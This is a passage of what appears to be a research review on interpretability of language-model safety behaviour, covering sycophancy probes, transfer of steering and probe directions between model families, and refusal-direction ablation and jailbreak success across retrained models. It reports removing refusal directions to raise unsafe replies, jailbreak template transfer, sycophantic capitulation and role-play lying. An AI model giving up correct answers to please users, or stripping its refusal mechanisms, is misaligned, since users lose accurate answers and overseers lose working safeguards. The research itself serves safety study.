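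The two studies may be compatible. In Genadi and colleagues' example from their contrast set, the conversations are identical until the model's second reply, so their probes must use some of that reply and could detect an apology. Aamir and Bin Adil used smaller models and tried to predict capitulation before the reply began.

They also found that models can give up correct answers at similar overall rates but respond differently to different kinds of pressure. Qwen gave up 41.8% of its correct answers and Llama 43.1%. Qwen gave them up more often when asked "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama gave them up more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than when asked "Are you sure?" (37.8%). Both differences were statistically significant.

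### The same heads, opposite effects

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched twelve models from five developers for attention heads linked to agreement with a false claim. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed when the user's stated belief was wrong rather than right. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads were also among the top heads for judging isolated statements true or false, whereas only about one head would overlap by chance.

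The finding that such heads exist replicates well, but silencing the shared heads had opposite effects on sycophancy in two models. It raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% in Gemma-2-2B and lowered it by 61 points in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on factual statements barely changed in either model.

In five models, many of the same heads also responded to opinions, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with cosines below 0.14. This resembles Baez and colleagues' result for Llama but not their result for Gemma. Pandey read activations before the model replied, so differences between the studies may come from the token position as well as the model.

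Pandey also tested whether the heads are sufficient by copying their outputs from runs in which the user was right into runs in which the user was wrong, then measuring how much of the difference between the runs this restored. To test whether the heads are necessary, Pandey replaced each head's output with its average. A positive score means the intervention had the expected effect.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity |
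|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | −5.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −20.1% |

Pandey attributes the failure of the necessity test in the 70B models to redundancy, meaning other components can do the same work. Redundancy alone would give scores near zero, but Llama-3.3-70B scored −20.1%, against −3.4% for random heads, which suggests that the replacement also had some effect in the opposite direction. The two 70B models share a base model, so they are not independent evidence about large models.

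### Sufficient but not necessary directions

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a similar gap for directions in Gemma-2-9B. They used system prompts to induce three modes of sycophancy, driven by warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict, in 948 situations involving social pressure. They subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt from the activation under each mode's prompt, then found the main directions of the difference.

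Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run at layer 18 recovered an average of 98% of the shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The standard deviations across situations were 34, 230 and 232 percentage points respectively, so only the approval-seeking figure is reliable.

To test necessity, the team removed the directions from a sycophantic run and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then rescaled it:

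necessity = (KL_directions − KL_random) / (KL_layer − KL_random)

A score of 0 means that removing the directions had no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 means that it had as much effect as deleting the layer's entire output. No mode scored above 0.07. The figure of under 7% is therefore a share of the disruption from deleting the layer's output, not a measure of how often the model stopped being sycophantic. The experiment also removed the directions at only one layer and the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still recover the missing information from the system prompt through attention.

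Redundant pathways could cause an ablation experiment to fail to replicate even when a steering experiment replicates. Suppose a model gives in whenever its total signal to agree is at least 1. Model A has one pathway, which supplies a signal of 1, and model B has two such pathways, including the one found in A. Adding either pathway's direction to a neutral run makes the model give in, so the steering experiment replicates. Removing the shared pathway stops the behaviour in A but not in B, because B's other pathway still supplies a signal of 1.

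Steering can therefore succeed in two models without both depending on the direction, and a failed ablation does not show that the second model lacks it. To tell whether a pathway is missing or redundant, researchers can test whether steering along the direction is enough to produce sycophancy in the same model, then remove several candidate directions together at every layer and token. The refusal studies showed a similar imbalance between steering and ablation.

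### Coverage across model families

The amount of evidence varies widely between forms of sycophancy. For each form, the table lists the model families in which the studies above detected it internally and those in which an intervention changed it.

| Form | Detected in | Changed by intervention in |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim | Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS, Gemma, Mistral, Phi | Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi |
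| Capitulation on facts | Gemma, Llama | Gemma, Llama |
| Agreement with opinions | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Gemma, Llama |
| Praise | Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS | Qwen, Llama |
| Warmth, approval and conflict-avoidance modes | Gemma | Gemma |

Reasoning models have had less attention. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations from four of them to predict how strongly each leaned towards the user's suggestion as it reasoned. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in this leaning for a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters and 48% for a Qwen-based one with 1.5 billion. These two models differ in both size and family, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

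The evidence on praise comes from one team and mostly from templates. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the effect of steering for praise by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are", and they note that no natural benchmark for praise was available. They left out emotional validation, mimicry and acceptance of the user's framing. None of the other studies compares directions for these behaviors across model families or measures prompt-level agreement.

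## Carrying a direction from one model to another

The studies above mostly extract a fresh direction in each model. Transfer tests whether a direction found in one model also works in another.

### How a transfer works

The source model, A, supplies the direction, and the target model, B, receives it. A careful transfer has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same neutral texts, such as encyclopedia sentences, and record an activation from each model for every text. Researchers usually read it at the end of the text, where both models have seen the same words even if their tokenizers differ.
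2. Fit a map that predicts B's activations from A's. A common choice is h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant offset. Ridge regression finds the M and b that give the smallest squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M.
3. Extract a direction in A from labelled texts and pass it through the map.
4. Test the result in B alongside B's own direction and a random one. B's own direction shows how large an effect was possible, and the random one shows how much of it any push would produce.

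The texts used to fit the map in the first step should be neutral, with no lies or harmful requests, so that the map isn't fitted to match the two models' representations of the concept. A transferred direction then works only if the concept's representation is similarly related to the rest of the activation space in both models.

Early tests often compared models of different sizes from one family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal steering vector, transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same effect as the receiving model's own vector, but both models come from the same developer.

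### The two transfer laws

A steering direction and a probe need different treatment, because one changes an activation and the other reads it.

Suppose steering adds δ to model A's activation h_A. The map's prediction for model B's activation then changes from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b. The offset b cancels, so the difference is Mδ. Multiplying a steering direction by the forward map's matrix M therefore carries it from A to B.

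A probe computes the score w·h_A, but in B only h_B is available. Researchers therefore fit a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, and substitute it into the score:

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The last term is the same for every text, so it does not affect the AUROC. The transferred probe is Nᵀw, the original probe w multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map N.

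The toy model shows why the difference matters. Let B be a copy of it with the first number of every activation multiplied by 10. The forward map multiplies the first number by 10, and the reverse map divides it by 10. The forward map turns the difference of means (3, 4) into (30, 4), which is B's own difference of means. The reverse map turns the probe (0.6, 0.8) into (0.06, 0.8), which gives the same scores in B as the original probe gives in A. The harmful instructions score 5.0 and 7.8, and the harmless ones 1.2 and 1.6. If we use the forward map on the probe instead, it becomes (6, 0.8). The harmful instructions then score 420.8 and 67.2 and the harmless ones 120 and 1.6, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

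If the map is a rotation, the two laws give the same result, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, and transposing that inverse gives back the forward map.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) credits both laws to earlier work by Chen and colleagues and tests what happens when they are swapped. Probes carried into a Gemma model kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC under the probe law, but only −10% to 17% under the steering law. A negative figure means the probe did worse than guessing. A researcher who used the wrong law would have concluded that Gemma represents these concepts differently.

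### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. They studied truthfulness using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment using positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. Testing both concepts on all six ordered pairs of models gave twelve comparisons, none of which involved refusal or deception.

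They first asked which direction suits each job within a single model. They computed a family of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ gives the difference of means. A smaller λ gives less weight to axes along which activations vary widely within a class, since that variation blurs a probe's scores.

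The best probes had a moderate λ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference of means for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, but steering along it still made true answers more likely relative to false ones. Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred an adjusted direction for probing and the difference of means for steering. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction would score better just because it was applied more strongly.

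The table gives the share of the target's own performance that each transferred direction kept, measured as above-chance AUROC for probes and as the size of the effect for steering. The figure in brackets is the variance the forward map explained on the concept's texts.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe / steering | Sentiment: probe / steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% / 64% (0.16) | 89% / 93% (0.33) |
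| Llama → Gemma | 89% / 44% (0.26) | 86% / 72% (0.47) |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% / 54% (0.14) | 91% / 65% (0.24) |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% / 53% (0.25) | 91% / 70% (0.37) |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% / 62% (0.15) | 91% / 70% (0.23) |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% / 69% (0.13) | 91% / 81% (0.28) |

Probes kept 81% to 91% and steering directions 44% to 93%, and the probe did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call 80% or more strong sharing and less than 50% weak sharing. By these thresholds, sentiment is strongly shared for both probing and steering from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. Truthfulness from Llama to Gemma is strongly shared for probing but weakly shared for steering. The other nine comparisons are inconclusive because steering fell between the two thresholds. The twelve comparisons are not independent, since each model appears in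 eight of them.

The probe figures also overstate how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes slowly near 1. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 means that the class averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Losing a third of that distance lowers the AUROC only to about 0.90, which still keeps 84% of the margin over chance. Measured by distance, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat steering in nine comparisons instead of eleven.

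A weak steering effect might also reflect a poor map rather than a difference between the models, because the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts. However, a better fit did not consistently go with stronger steering. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma had the best fit on the concept texts and gave the weakest steering, while the map from Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit and gave the strongest.

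A transferred direction can also work without resembling the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's difference of means, but they produced 72% and 70% of that direction's steering effect. A study that compared only cosines would have counted both transfers as failures. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's difference of means lies along axes unrelated to sentiment.

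The paper also tests a concept closer to refusal, called "unknown", which separates questions a model cannot answer correctly from those it can. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering towards "unknown" makes a model say "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly and inconsistently. Transferred directions produced 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own direction. As with truthfulness, transfer preserved more of the probes' performance than of the steering effect, but here the gap was wider.

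### Flexible and rigid maps

A map fitted on the wrong texts can produce the target's direction by itself. For two models with activations of 4,096 numbers, M has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. Each pair of activations gives the map 4,096 numbers to match, so a contrast set of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts gives it 1,048,576. M then has 16 adjustable entries per number and can normally match them all exactly. The 12,800 neutral texts that Sadeghi and Becker used would give about 52 million numbers at this width, or about three per entry.

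Suppose M does match every prompt in the contrast set, so that it sends each of A's activations x to B's activation y. Because M is linear, it also sends averages to averages:

M r_A = M(mean x⁺ − mean x⁻) = mean y⁺ − mean y⁻ = r_B

The transferred direction equals the target's own direction, with a cosine of exactly 1, whatever A represents, even if random numbers replace A's activations.

Using more prompts does not fully solve the problem. If the map includes an offset and is fitted without a ridge penalty, the equation also holds for any number of prompts, as long as some linear score in A equals 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. A perfect match then shows only that A separates the two classes, which researchers can establish by repeating the method.

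In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) measured this bias. They fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts, then passed random source directions through the maps. The mapped directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. By chance, these cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

At this width a rotation map still has 8,386,560 free parameters, half as many as the flexible map, but it has the advantage that it cannot stretch. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 in B but by only 0.1 along one axis in A, where other differences are around 10. A flexible map can multiply that axis by 100 and shrink the others until A looks like B, while a rotation leaves the difference at 0.1.

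A rotation can turn any single direction into any other. If researchers fit it on a contrast set, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts may be the largest difference the two models share, and the best-fitting rotation will then line up the two gaps first. Researchers therefore need to fit a rigid map, like a flexible one, on different texts from the ones they test it on, as Murphy and Brostow did in their word experiments.

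Sadeghi and Becker fitted rotations on their neutral texts as a control. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the rotated probes did about as well as those carried by the flexible map, keeping 80% to 95% of their above-chance AUROC. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% under the flexible map. For probing truthfulness, the agreement between these three families therefore does not depend on stretching. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotations, so whether this also holds for steering remains open.

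### Refusal carried to other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether refusal directions from transformers work in models with other architectures. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model. Instead of using attention, it keeps a running summary that it updates at each token. RWKV-6 is also recurrent but updates its summary differently, and Zamba2 mixes Mamba blocks with a few attention blocks. These models come from different developers, so they differ from the source models in training data as well as architecture.

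The team rotated a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B into each target model, ablated it there, and measured how often the target gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts. For comparison, they carried over a random direction with the same map, removed its component along the target's own refusal direction, and ablated what remained.

| Target and source | No intervention | Transferred direction | Random direction |
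|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, from Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, from Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, from Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba blocks, from Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention blocks, from Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the transferred directions raised unsafe replies as much as the model's own direction, which raised them to 41.5%, and random directions had no effect. In RWKV-6, a random direction produced 57% of the increase that the transferred direction produced. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (49.0% to 60.2% for the transferred direction and 27.3% to 37.8% for the random one), so the transferred direction had an effect beyond that of a random one. In Zamba2's attention blocks the intervals do overlap, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not treat that result as decisive.

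The size of these gaps depends on how researchers score the replies. A keyword check for refusal phrases near the start of each RWKV-6 reply counted 28.3% of replies as refusals with the transferred direction and 0.7% with the random one, which makes the effect seem far more specific to the transferred direction. But the check also counted many replies that opened with an apology and then complied or became repetitive. In another test, a direction carried from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral seemed to raise unsafe replies to 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent, so the team did not use that result as evidence.

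The evidence for Bosco and Srinivasan's conclusion that refusal is a single representation shared across architectures is weaker than it appears in the table. After rotation, the transferred directions had a cosine of about 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction and 1.00 with RWKV-6's. Ablating them must therefore have nearly the same effect as ablating the target's own direction, so the experiment mainly confirms that each target has a direction that influences refusal. Whether the models share that direction depends on whether the rotation could have produced the match without help.

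Two steps helped the rotation carry the refusal direction between models. The team fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit could line up the two models' refusal directions directly. They also had to rescale every coordinate to the same spread before fitting. Without rescaling, the carried direction's cosine with Falcon-Mamba's own was only 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral, and ablation barely changed the model's behaviour. Rescaling each coordinate separately stretches the space, so the whole procedure is not rigid even though the rotation is.

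Two of the team's controls only partly address this concern. When the team fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC of a transferred harm probe fell from 1.00 to 0.33. But if the shuffle paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, the drop may reflect only the lost separation between the two classes. Shuffling within each class would have preserved that separation.

The other control held out one of eight prompt categories at a time. The transferred probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe were both weakest on discrimination (with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.78), and their AUROCs correlated at 0.99 across the eight categories. A map that had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own direction would also produce this pattern, because two nearly identical probes would have similar AUROCs in every category, though Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it would not.

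Their most practical result does not depend on the claim about shared representation. They compared two methods using the same number of labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba, between 4 and 64. One method computed a direction from scratch, and the other fitted a map to transfer a direction from Llama. On a category of harm that neither method had used, the transferred direction's AUROC was higher by 0.032 to 0.046 for every number of prompts tested. With false alarms held at 5%, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed from scratch. The advantage disappeared on categories that both methods had used. A developer with few labels for a new model could therefore gain from transfer.

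*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also tests refusal, on 42 pairs of models, but with maps fitted without the contrast set or any other refusal data. It compares each transferred direction with no steering as a floor and with the receiving model's own direction as a ceiling. Because a map can change a direction's scale, the study reports results at the original steering strength and at a strength chosen again on validation prompts. A failure only at the original strength might come from the scale rather than the direction.

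### Comparing models without a fitted map

Researchers can also avoid fitting a map by comparing each activation with the model's activations on a shared set of texts, called anchors, as Bakker and Louizos do. *Rift* uses 48 neutral prompts as anchors and represents each activation by its cosine similarities to the anchor activations. These codes have 48 entries in every model and don't change when the activation space is rotated, so the study calls them basis-free.

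The study covers Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts honestly and, under a role-play instruction, dishonestly. A probe trained on one model's codes separated lies from honest answers in the other two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 (mean 0.933).

All these lies used the same role-play template, so the probe might have detected the template rather than the lying. The study therefore added a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format in one model family and tested on the other format in another family had a mean AUROC of 0.821. Changing only the format, within a single family, gave 0.873, so most of the loss came from the change of format rather than the change of family.

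Prompt length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the prompts that asked for lies were longer. When the study padded the honest prompts with filler to equal length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler changed Phi-3's codes far more than the other models' codes, and the results don't establish whether the original success depended on length or the padding itself caused the failure. Of the three pairs of model families, only Qwen and SmolLM2 passed the length control, and both models have fewer than two billion parameters.

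The codes also discard information, because they reduce an activation of well over a thousand numbers to 48 cosines. A probe that fails to transfer might depend on the discarded information. Success also depends on the choice of anchors, and *Rift* tests only one set.

Anchors can transfer both probes and steering directions. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages directions from several source models in a shared anchor space, then reconstructs the result in a new model using only that model's activations on the anchors. This step needs no labelled examples of the behaviour from the new model, so that model's own direction cannot leak into the reconstruction, as it can when a map is fitted on a contrast set.

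However, a direction that can be used to detect deception may not work for steering, even in the model it came from. *Rift* added the deception direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B while the model answered eight questions that it normally gets right. The correct word was missing from all eight replies, which met a loose criterion for success, but the replies were incoherent or drifted into fiction, and none contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction from dishonest runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

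## Models trained to differ only in pretraining data or seed

Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in training text, tokenizer, architecture and post-training. When a finding from one doesn't replicate in another, researchers can't tell which difference is responsible. Chang and colleagues instead compared models that differ only in their pretraining data and seed.

### The grid of 150 models

Their base models come from DataDecide, an open suite for comparing pretraining corpora. It covers 25 data recipes based on five families of web text, and several are different filterings of the same source. For each recipe, the suite includes three models with a billion parameters. The three have the same architecture and tokenizer and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, but they started from different seeds.

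Chang and colleagues post-trained all 75 base models the same way, first fine-tuning them on example replies, about 13% of which were safety data, and then training them on pairs of better and worse replies. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

They tested each model on 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that word a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. They sampled 20 replies per prompt and used a classifier, WildGuard, to label each reply as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its replies that aren't refusals.

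To measure prompt-level agreement, the team correlated these rates between every pair of models. With only 20 replies per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected for it:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities, meaning how well each model's rates would correlate with the rates from a fresh set of 20 replies from the same model. In twelve models from the main recipe, the raw correlation between copies of one run was 0.930 and the reliabilities were around 0.945, so the corrected correlation is about 0.984.

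| Pair of models | What they share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two post-trained copies of one run | Base model and recipe | 0.984 |
| Two runs of one recipe | Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Runs of different recipes | Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. The team predicted this order but also expected the recipe to matter at least as much as the seed. Within the main recipe, the gap between copies and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion.

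WildGuard makes many mistakes on these prompts. In an audit of 383 replies from across the grid, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while human labellers put the figure at 30%. Copies of one run write nearly identical replies, so a repeated mistake could inflate their agreement. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Copies still agreed more than separate runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The classifier's errors don't seem to cause the gap, although this check gives only a rough estimate of its size.

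Even 0.811 overstates how similar two runs are, because some jailbreak templates work on almost every model and some requests are easy to refuse. The team could separate these effects in 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 templates with 300 requests. After they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the correlation was still 0.946 between copies of one run, but only 0.421 between two runs of one recipe and 0.365 between runs of different recipes.

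These differences are large enough to change what a safety test finds. The template that works best on one model is also the best on a copy of the same run 67% of the time, but on another run of the same recipe only 27% of the time. The team also used the pattern of rates to match each model to its copy among all 75 runs. Every match was correct, and 98% were still correct with only 50 random prompts. They identified the recipe of a run that the method had not seen in only 24 of 50 cases, although guessing would succeed in about 2 of 50.

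### How often models fail and on which prompts

The recipe does seem to affect how often a model fails. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rate across the 150 models, while the run within a recipe accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

This is compatible with the recipe's small effect on the correlations, because a correlation ignores a model's overall level. Suppose three models have these non-refusal rates on four prompts:

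| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Model C | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Models A and B correlate perfectly, although B fails much more often. Models A and C fail equally often but correlate at only 0.6, because different prompts work on them. In the grid, changing the recipe is partly like going from A to B, where the failure rate changes, while changing the run is more like going from A to C, where the prompts that work change.

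The 49% is also a share of a small amount of variation. Average rates have a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points across recipes, while one model's rates have a standard deviation of about 35 points across prompts. The recipe can therefore explain much of the variation in averages while leaving the differences between prompts almost unchanged.

The 49% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The recipe's share fell to 23% when the team replaced the WildGuard classifier with Qwen3Guard, and it was 12% on harmless prompts. The correlations are much more robust, since copies of one run agreed more than separate runs did under both classifiers and on every set of prompts.

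The small effect of the recipe on the correlations may also depend on which recipes DataDecide includes. One recipe keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its runs correlate with each other at 0.794, much like those of other recipes, but they correlate with models from other recipes at only 0.647. For this recipe, changing to another recipe lowers the correlation almost as much as changing the run does (0.146 compared with 0.179). The other recipes are more alike, and commercial developers' corpora may differ from one another more than most of these recipes do.

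### Rerunning the same seed

The seed might determine which jailbreaks work, through either the initial weights or the order of the data. To test this, Chang and colleagues retrained one of the base models twice with its original seed, so both reruns started from the same weights as the original and trained on the same text in the same order.

The supposedly identical runs still produced different models. Some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. In a short test, the weights of such runs differed after the first training step. By the end of training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

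Models built on these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run. Sharing a seed therefore produced only about 18% of the increase in correlation that came from sharing a run. On harmless prompts, same-seed pairs correlated less than different-seed pairs (0.819 versus 0.851).

The team also trained two hybrid runs, each combining one run's initial weights with another's data order. Pairs that shared only the initial weights and pairs that shared only the data order both correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Two copies of a model share the outcome of one particular training run. A developer can't recreate that outcome from the seed, so other researchers need the trained weights to study the same model.

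### Changing the safety data

All these models learned to refuse from the same examples, so the team repeated the post-training on the main recipe's three base models, replacing the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources. With the new data, copies of one run correlated at 0.966 and separate runs at 0.788. The gap of 0.178 was nearly the same as before.

Two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on each of the two sets of safety data, correlated at only 0.558. Chang and colleagues had predicted a value above 0.811, the correlation between separate runs of one recipe with the same safety data. Changing 13% of the fine-tuning examples therefore had a larger effect on which prompts worked than repeating all of pretraining. Two models that differed in both pretraining run and safety data correlated at 0.470, so the base model still made some difference.

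The loss of agreement depended strongly on the prompts. Models from one run correlated across the two sets of safety data at 0.821 on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, but at 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, which may explain most of the drop.

This experiment used one recipe and one alternative set of safety data, but it still limits the main result to models with the same post-training. Released assistants from different developers differ in both their safety data and their pretraining runs, so two of them may agree on individual prompts much less than the grid's 0.779.

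### Refusal directions in separate runs

Two runs could respond to different jailbreaks because refusal works differently inside them, or because the same mechanism reacts to different prompts. To find out which, Chang and colleagues studied twelve models: the main recipe's three base models, each post-trained with four seeds. They computed a refusal direction in each model as the difference in mean activations between 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions.

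Refusal directions from copies of the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between separate runs the average was −0.021, and every pair fell between −0.046 and 0.046, as expected when each run has its own coordinate system. These separate runs were trained on the same corpus, so a near-zero cosine between models trained on different data is not evidence that the data caused the difference.

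Repeating the method worked in all twelve models, although the best layer and token position varied. Ablating a model's own direction raised its non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Ablating a random direction, which the team tried in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Carrying a direction between runs

The team then ablated a direction from a different run in each of the twelve models, with and without a rotation map. They measured its effect relative to that of the model's own direction:

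relative rise = (rate with the transferred direction − rate before) / (rate with the model's own direction − rate before)

One model, for example, failed to refuse 23.4% of plain harmful requests before any intervention and 95.4% after its own direction was ablated. Ablating the rotated direction from another run instead produced 78.7% of that increase (a relative rise of 0.787), which brings the rate to about 80%.

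| Direction ablated | Mean relative rise |
|---|---|
| From a copy of the same run, no rotation | 1.007 |
| From another run, no rotation | 0.003 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.903 |
| From another run, rotated with a map fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 |

Without a rotation, a direction from another run had almost no effect, even though it worked well in its own model. McCann found that unrotated steering vectors could reverse their effect between Pythia seeds, but no reversal occurred here. With a rotation, the direction met the preset criterion in eleven of the twelve models. The criterion required a relative rise of at least 0.5 that was also at least 0.3 higher than the rise with the mismatched map. The relative rise in the twelfth model was 0.427. It was above 1 in six models and highest, at about 1.2, in the two where the model's own direction had worked least well.

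However, the team fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless instructions, as Bosco and Srinivasan did in their transfer between architectures. These instructions differed from those that defined the directions, and the fit included activations from nearly every token position. The fit could still have lined up the two models' responses to harm, and a diagnostic suggested that it depended partly on tokens from the chat template. The mismatched map shows that an arbitrary rotation would not work, but it does not rule out that the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions helped the fitted rotation work.

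The effect also did not consistently increase with the rotated direction's similarity to the model's own direction. In three models, rotated directions with a best cosine of only about 0.5 had relative rises between 0.90 and 1.20, while in three others, directions with cosines above 0.9 had relative rises of 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling could explain the high rises in the first group, because even a partly aligned direction may remove nearly all refusals, but it can't explain the lower rises in the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transfer the direction to another run, but they don't claim that it becomes that run's own direction.

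All three runs in this test used the same recipe, so the test shows that a refusal direction can carry over from one run to another, but not whether it would carry over to a model trained on a different corpus. Testing a change of corpus alone would require repeating the experiment between models trained on two of DataDecide's recipes.

### Refusal scores and behaviour

Researchers can avoid the map by correlating two models' refusal scores on the same prompts. A prompt's refusal score in each model is the projection of its activation onto that model's own refusal direction.

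At the layer and token the team fixed in advance, scores correlated at about 0.96 between copies of one run and about 0.56 between separate runs. The team had expected separate runs to differ less in their scores than in their behaviour, but the difference in scores was more than twice as large. Two runs can therefore both have a refusal direction that works, even though different prompts score highly on each, as in the table of eight prompts at the start.

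The team then tested whether these disagreements correlate with differences in behaviour. For two runs of the same recipe, they correlated the difference in refusal score on each prompt with the difference in non-refusal rate. They reversed the sign, so a positive value means that the run with the higher refusal score tends to refuse more. After exploring all the layers in the main recipe, they chose the last prompt token at layer 13 of 16 and predicted that the correlation would hold there in the other 24 recipes.

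The refusal score was related to behaviour in every one of those recipes. The average over 72 pairs of runs was 0.575, and the recipes' values ranged from 0.437 to 0.701. This is the most direct evidence so far that an internal safety finding holds across corpora when nothing else about the training changes. The result depends on reading the score at the right place, because at layer 11 and the token before it, values ranged from −0.042 to 0.511. A researcher who looked only there might have concluded that the corpus determines whether the refusal score is related to behaviour.

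Layer 13 is close to the end of the model, so the refusal score might only reflect the reply the model was about to give. To check this, the team used the same activation to estimate how likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal. After they controlled for this estimate, the link weakened only slightly, from 0.575 to 0.528.

### Transplanting scores between runs

A correlation can't show that the scores cause the difference in behaviour. Chang and colleagues tested whether they do by editing a model from one run (M) to give it the scores of a model from another run (O).

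1. Compute the refusal scores of both models on every prompt, each along its own direction. Standardise them within each model by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Call the results z_M and z_O.
2. While M replies to a prompt, add σ_M(z_O − z_M) times M's own refusal direction to its activation at layer 13. Do this at the last token of the prompt and at every token that M generates.
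3. Measure M's non-refusal rates again and correlate them with O's.

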